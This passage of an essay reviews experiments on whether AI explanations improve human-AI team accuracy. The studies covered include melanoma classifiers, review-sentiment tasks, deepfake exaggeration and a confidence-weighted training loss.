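| Support | Clinicians' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2% |
| The classifier's diagnosis | 72.3% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The classifier's diagnosis helped the clinicians, but the further gain from adding an explanation was not statistically significant. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the classifier by 18 percent. When the classifier was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 68 percent of the time with explanations and 63 percent without. This difference could be due to chance, but explanations should lower that rate rather than raise it.

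A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues improved the classifier by also training it on images without explanations, and showed dermatologists only the explanation it was most confident in. The 76 dermatologists were 79.9 percent accurate with the diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent accurate with the explanation added, a statistically significant difference.

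Each dermatologist judged only 16 images, so the gain is less than half an image per person. Everyone saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but people can get better at a task without remembering individual cases. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have settled this.

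Both studies used the same rationale-trained classifier with the explanations switched on or off. They therefore test whether showing an explanation helps, not whether training on human rationales made the classifier a better adviser. In both, the classifier's accuracy on its main test set was higher than that of the doctors it advised.

### Better-liked explanations

Training on human rationales more clearly improves how people rate a model's explanations. In Strout and Zhang's comparison, crowd workers preferred the passages picked by the rationale-trained classifier for 43 percent of the film reviews, preferred those picked by the label-only classifier for 20 percent, and rated the two equal for the rest. One reason seems to be that the label-only classifier often picked sentences about the plot, while the rationale-trained one picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

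The workers saw the classification and judged how well the passages supported it. They saw only the 166 reviews that both classifiers had classified correctly, so someone who accepted every classification without reading would have made no mistakes. The comparison can't show whether the preferred passages would help a person notice an error.

There is weak evidence that people might decide worse with a rationale-trained model. On reviews that both classifiers got wrong, the rationale-trained one tended to select passages that supported the wrong answer, while the other selected more that supported the right one. The published accuracies imply that there were only nine such reviews, and Strout and Zhang call this analysis too small to be conclusive. But we would expect this result if the rationale-trained classifier had learned to find convincing evidence for whichever label it chose.

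People can also make better decisions with a model whose examples they barely prefer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people compared examples from the two models side by side and chose the human-compatible model's as more similar only 53 percent of the time for butterflies, barely above chance, and 52 percent for X-rays, not significantly different from chance. Yet the same model's examples led to much better decisions. This may be partly because the comparison covered examples from only one class, while the decisions depended on examples from both.

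### Explanations that persuade either way

Bansal and colleagues came close to testing whether people would decide better if a model learned to produce explanations as good as a human expert's. They gave participants explanations that a person had written or selected, while the participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

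Bansal and colleagues list earlier studies reporting that explanations help, but in all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the human-AI team. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with an AI that reached 87 percent alone. In such a case, anything that makes people follow the AI will raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They also gave a baseline group the AI's answer with its confidence, which takes no extra work to provide.

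On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89 percent, which is complementary performance because it beats both people and the AI alone. Adding highlighted words for the AI's answer gave 88 percent. On the other two tasks, showing the AI's answer and confidence also produced complementary performance, and no kind of explanation significantly improved on it. For the reviews, one of the researchers had picked a short, convincing phrase for each label. For the logic questions, the explanations came from a preparation book, and the researchers wrote similar arguments for the wrong options.

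On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. In the earlier formula, explanations raised a and lowered r. Suppose that with model A a person adopts 60 percent of the good advice and rejects 80 percent of the bad, for a team accuracy of 81.6 percent. If an explanation changes these shares to 70 and 60 percent, the person follows the model more often, but team accuracy becomes 81.2 percent.

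The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of these cases were reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes. People can spot a bad explanation more easily when they already know the answer. They don't have this protection on cases that they and the AI both get wrong, which is another reason to worry about shared errors.

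People still liked the explanations. On the beer task, 70 percent of participants who saw the researcher's phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

These tests of expert explanations are limited because a single highlighted phrase leaves out most of what an expert could say. Still, they make it hard to argue that more human-like explanations will improve decisions by themselves. A rationale-trained model's explanations would presumably help people no more than explanations from the experts it learned from.

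### Explanations that people can check

A more promising idea is that an explanation helps if it makes the answer easier to verify than to work out. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) applies this to chest X-rays, with support that encourages clinicians to try to verify the AI's prediction before accepting it.

By this standard, some highlights are much better than others. If a model answers that Susan called five people and highlights the sentences about her friends, a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. But when a model calls a long review positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader learns only that the review contains some praise. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a book review starts well and ends badly, and the AI wrongly calls it positive. Highlighting the most positive sentence accurately shows the evidence for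 "positive", but a reader who reads only that sentence will be misled. Highlighting the strongest evidence for both labels gives the reader a better chance of catching the mistake, although it did not significantly raise overall accuracy either.

Human annotations might help people see evidence more easily instead of justifying a decision. Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Caricatures*, collected over 20,000 annotations of places where fake videos looked unnatural. They trained a model to find such places and then exaggerate the movements there, so that a slightly odd mouth becomes grossly distorted. Viewers recognised 53 percent of fakes without help, 78 percent with a text label saying the video was fake, and 94 percent with the exaggerated version.

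The advice in this experiment was always right, because the researchers labelled or distorted only videos they knew to be fake. The experiment shows that people heed a visible distortion more than a text warning. They might heed it just as much if the model distorted a real video by mistake, which would be a serious fault in a tool for checking news. The researchers also didn't show viewers distortions from a model trained without human marks. When they compared the detectors themselves, training on human marks raised the average AUC of a smaller version from 83.7 to 86.0 percent.

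### Training for the team

Developers can also train a model for team accuracy directly. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, start from the observation that people mostly take advice when they are unsure of their own answer. Advice on easy cases is wasted, so the model should concentrate on the cases that people find hard. Their training loss is

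Σ_i (1 − C_i) · label loss on example i

where C_i is a person's confidence in their own answer, from 0 to 1. The weight has a simple meaning. Suppose people adopt the model's answer whenever their confidence is below some threshold. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a person with confidence C_i adopts the advice with probability 1 − C_i. Each example therefore counts in proportion to the chance that someone will use the model's answer.

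They tested this on pictures of five familiar objects, such as churches and golf balls, and five kinds of dog that are hard to tell apart. They used the share of people who gave the most common answer as a stand-in for confidence. They collected about nine answers for each of 500 pictures and trained a second model to estimate confidence for the rest. In the main experiment, 130 people classified pictures with help from either the standard or the weighted model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

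| | People alone | Standard model alone | Weighted model alone | People with standard model | People with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86 | 86 | 63 | 82 | 86 |
| Dogs | 46 | 61 | 71 | 55 | 64 |
| All pictures | 66 | 73 | 67 | 68 | 75 |

The weighted model was 6 points less accurate than the standard one but made people 7 points more accurate. People working with the weighted model did better than either they or the model did alone, while people working with the standard model did worse than that model would have done alone. This matches the example of the invented models A and B, but with real people. The weighted model was bad at recognising objects, but people could recognise objects such as churches without its help.

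In simulations, the method helped most when the standard model was good at the same cases as people. If rationale training leads models to make mistakes on the same cases as people, this kind of weighting should be especially useful for rationale-trained models, though the experiment didn't include any.

The result depends on the model having limited accuracy, so that doing better on some cases means doing worse on others. With full training, the network would have become extremely accurate on all the pictures, so the researchers stopped training early, at about 65 percent accuracy.

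The method needs only several people's answers to a sample of cases, not their reasons. It also suggests that the most valuable reasons for a team are probably those that experts give on cases ordinary users get wrong. A highlight on an obviously positive review, for example, may improve the model's accuracy, but users don't need help with that review. Most rationale datasets cover whatever cases the annotators happened to label, and CYBORG kept only those they got right.

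### When the AI is already better than the expert

All of this assumes the person has something to contribute. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

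If a physician of this kind had the final say on 100 of the very hard cases, and their errors were independent of the system's, the system alone would be right in about 53 cases and the physician alone in about 6. The best possible team accuracy would therefore be 89 percent. Even if the physician corrected all six of those mistakes, the team would beat the system only if the physician wrongly overruled it in at most five of the 53 cases. The doctors and crowd workers in the experiments above were far less selective than that.

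Training such a system to diagnose the way physicians do could easily make it worse. If physicians reach the right answer only a third of the time, their reasons must often be wrong or incomplete. Experts could still teach it standards that people set, such as the risk rules in FLAME's templates or which risks patients are willing to accept. However, FLAME's reported accuracy is for the system alone, not for the staff who would use it.

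Experts could also help by showing which evidence a colleague would need to check a diagnosis. A system could find the answer in its own way, then learn from people how to present the test result or the region of a scan that confirms it. It is unclear whether this would help physicians catch the remaining 17 percent of errors, because a system that gets the diagnosis wrong may also present evidence that seems to confirm it. A useful experiment would measure a and r separately on such cases and compare the results with those for a label-only system of equal accuracy.
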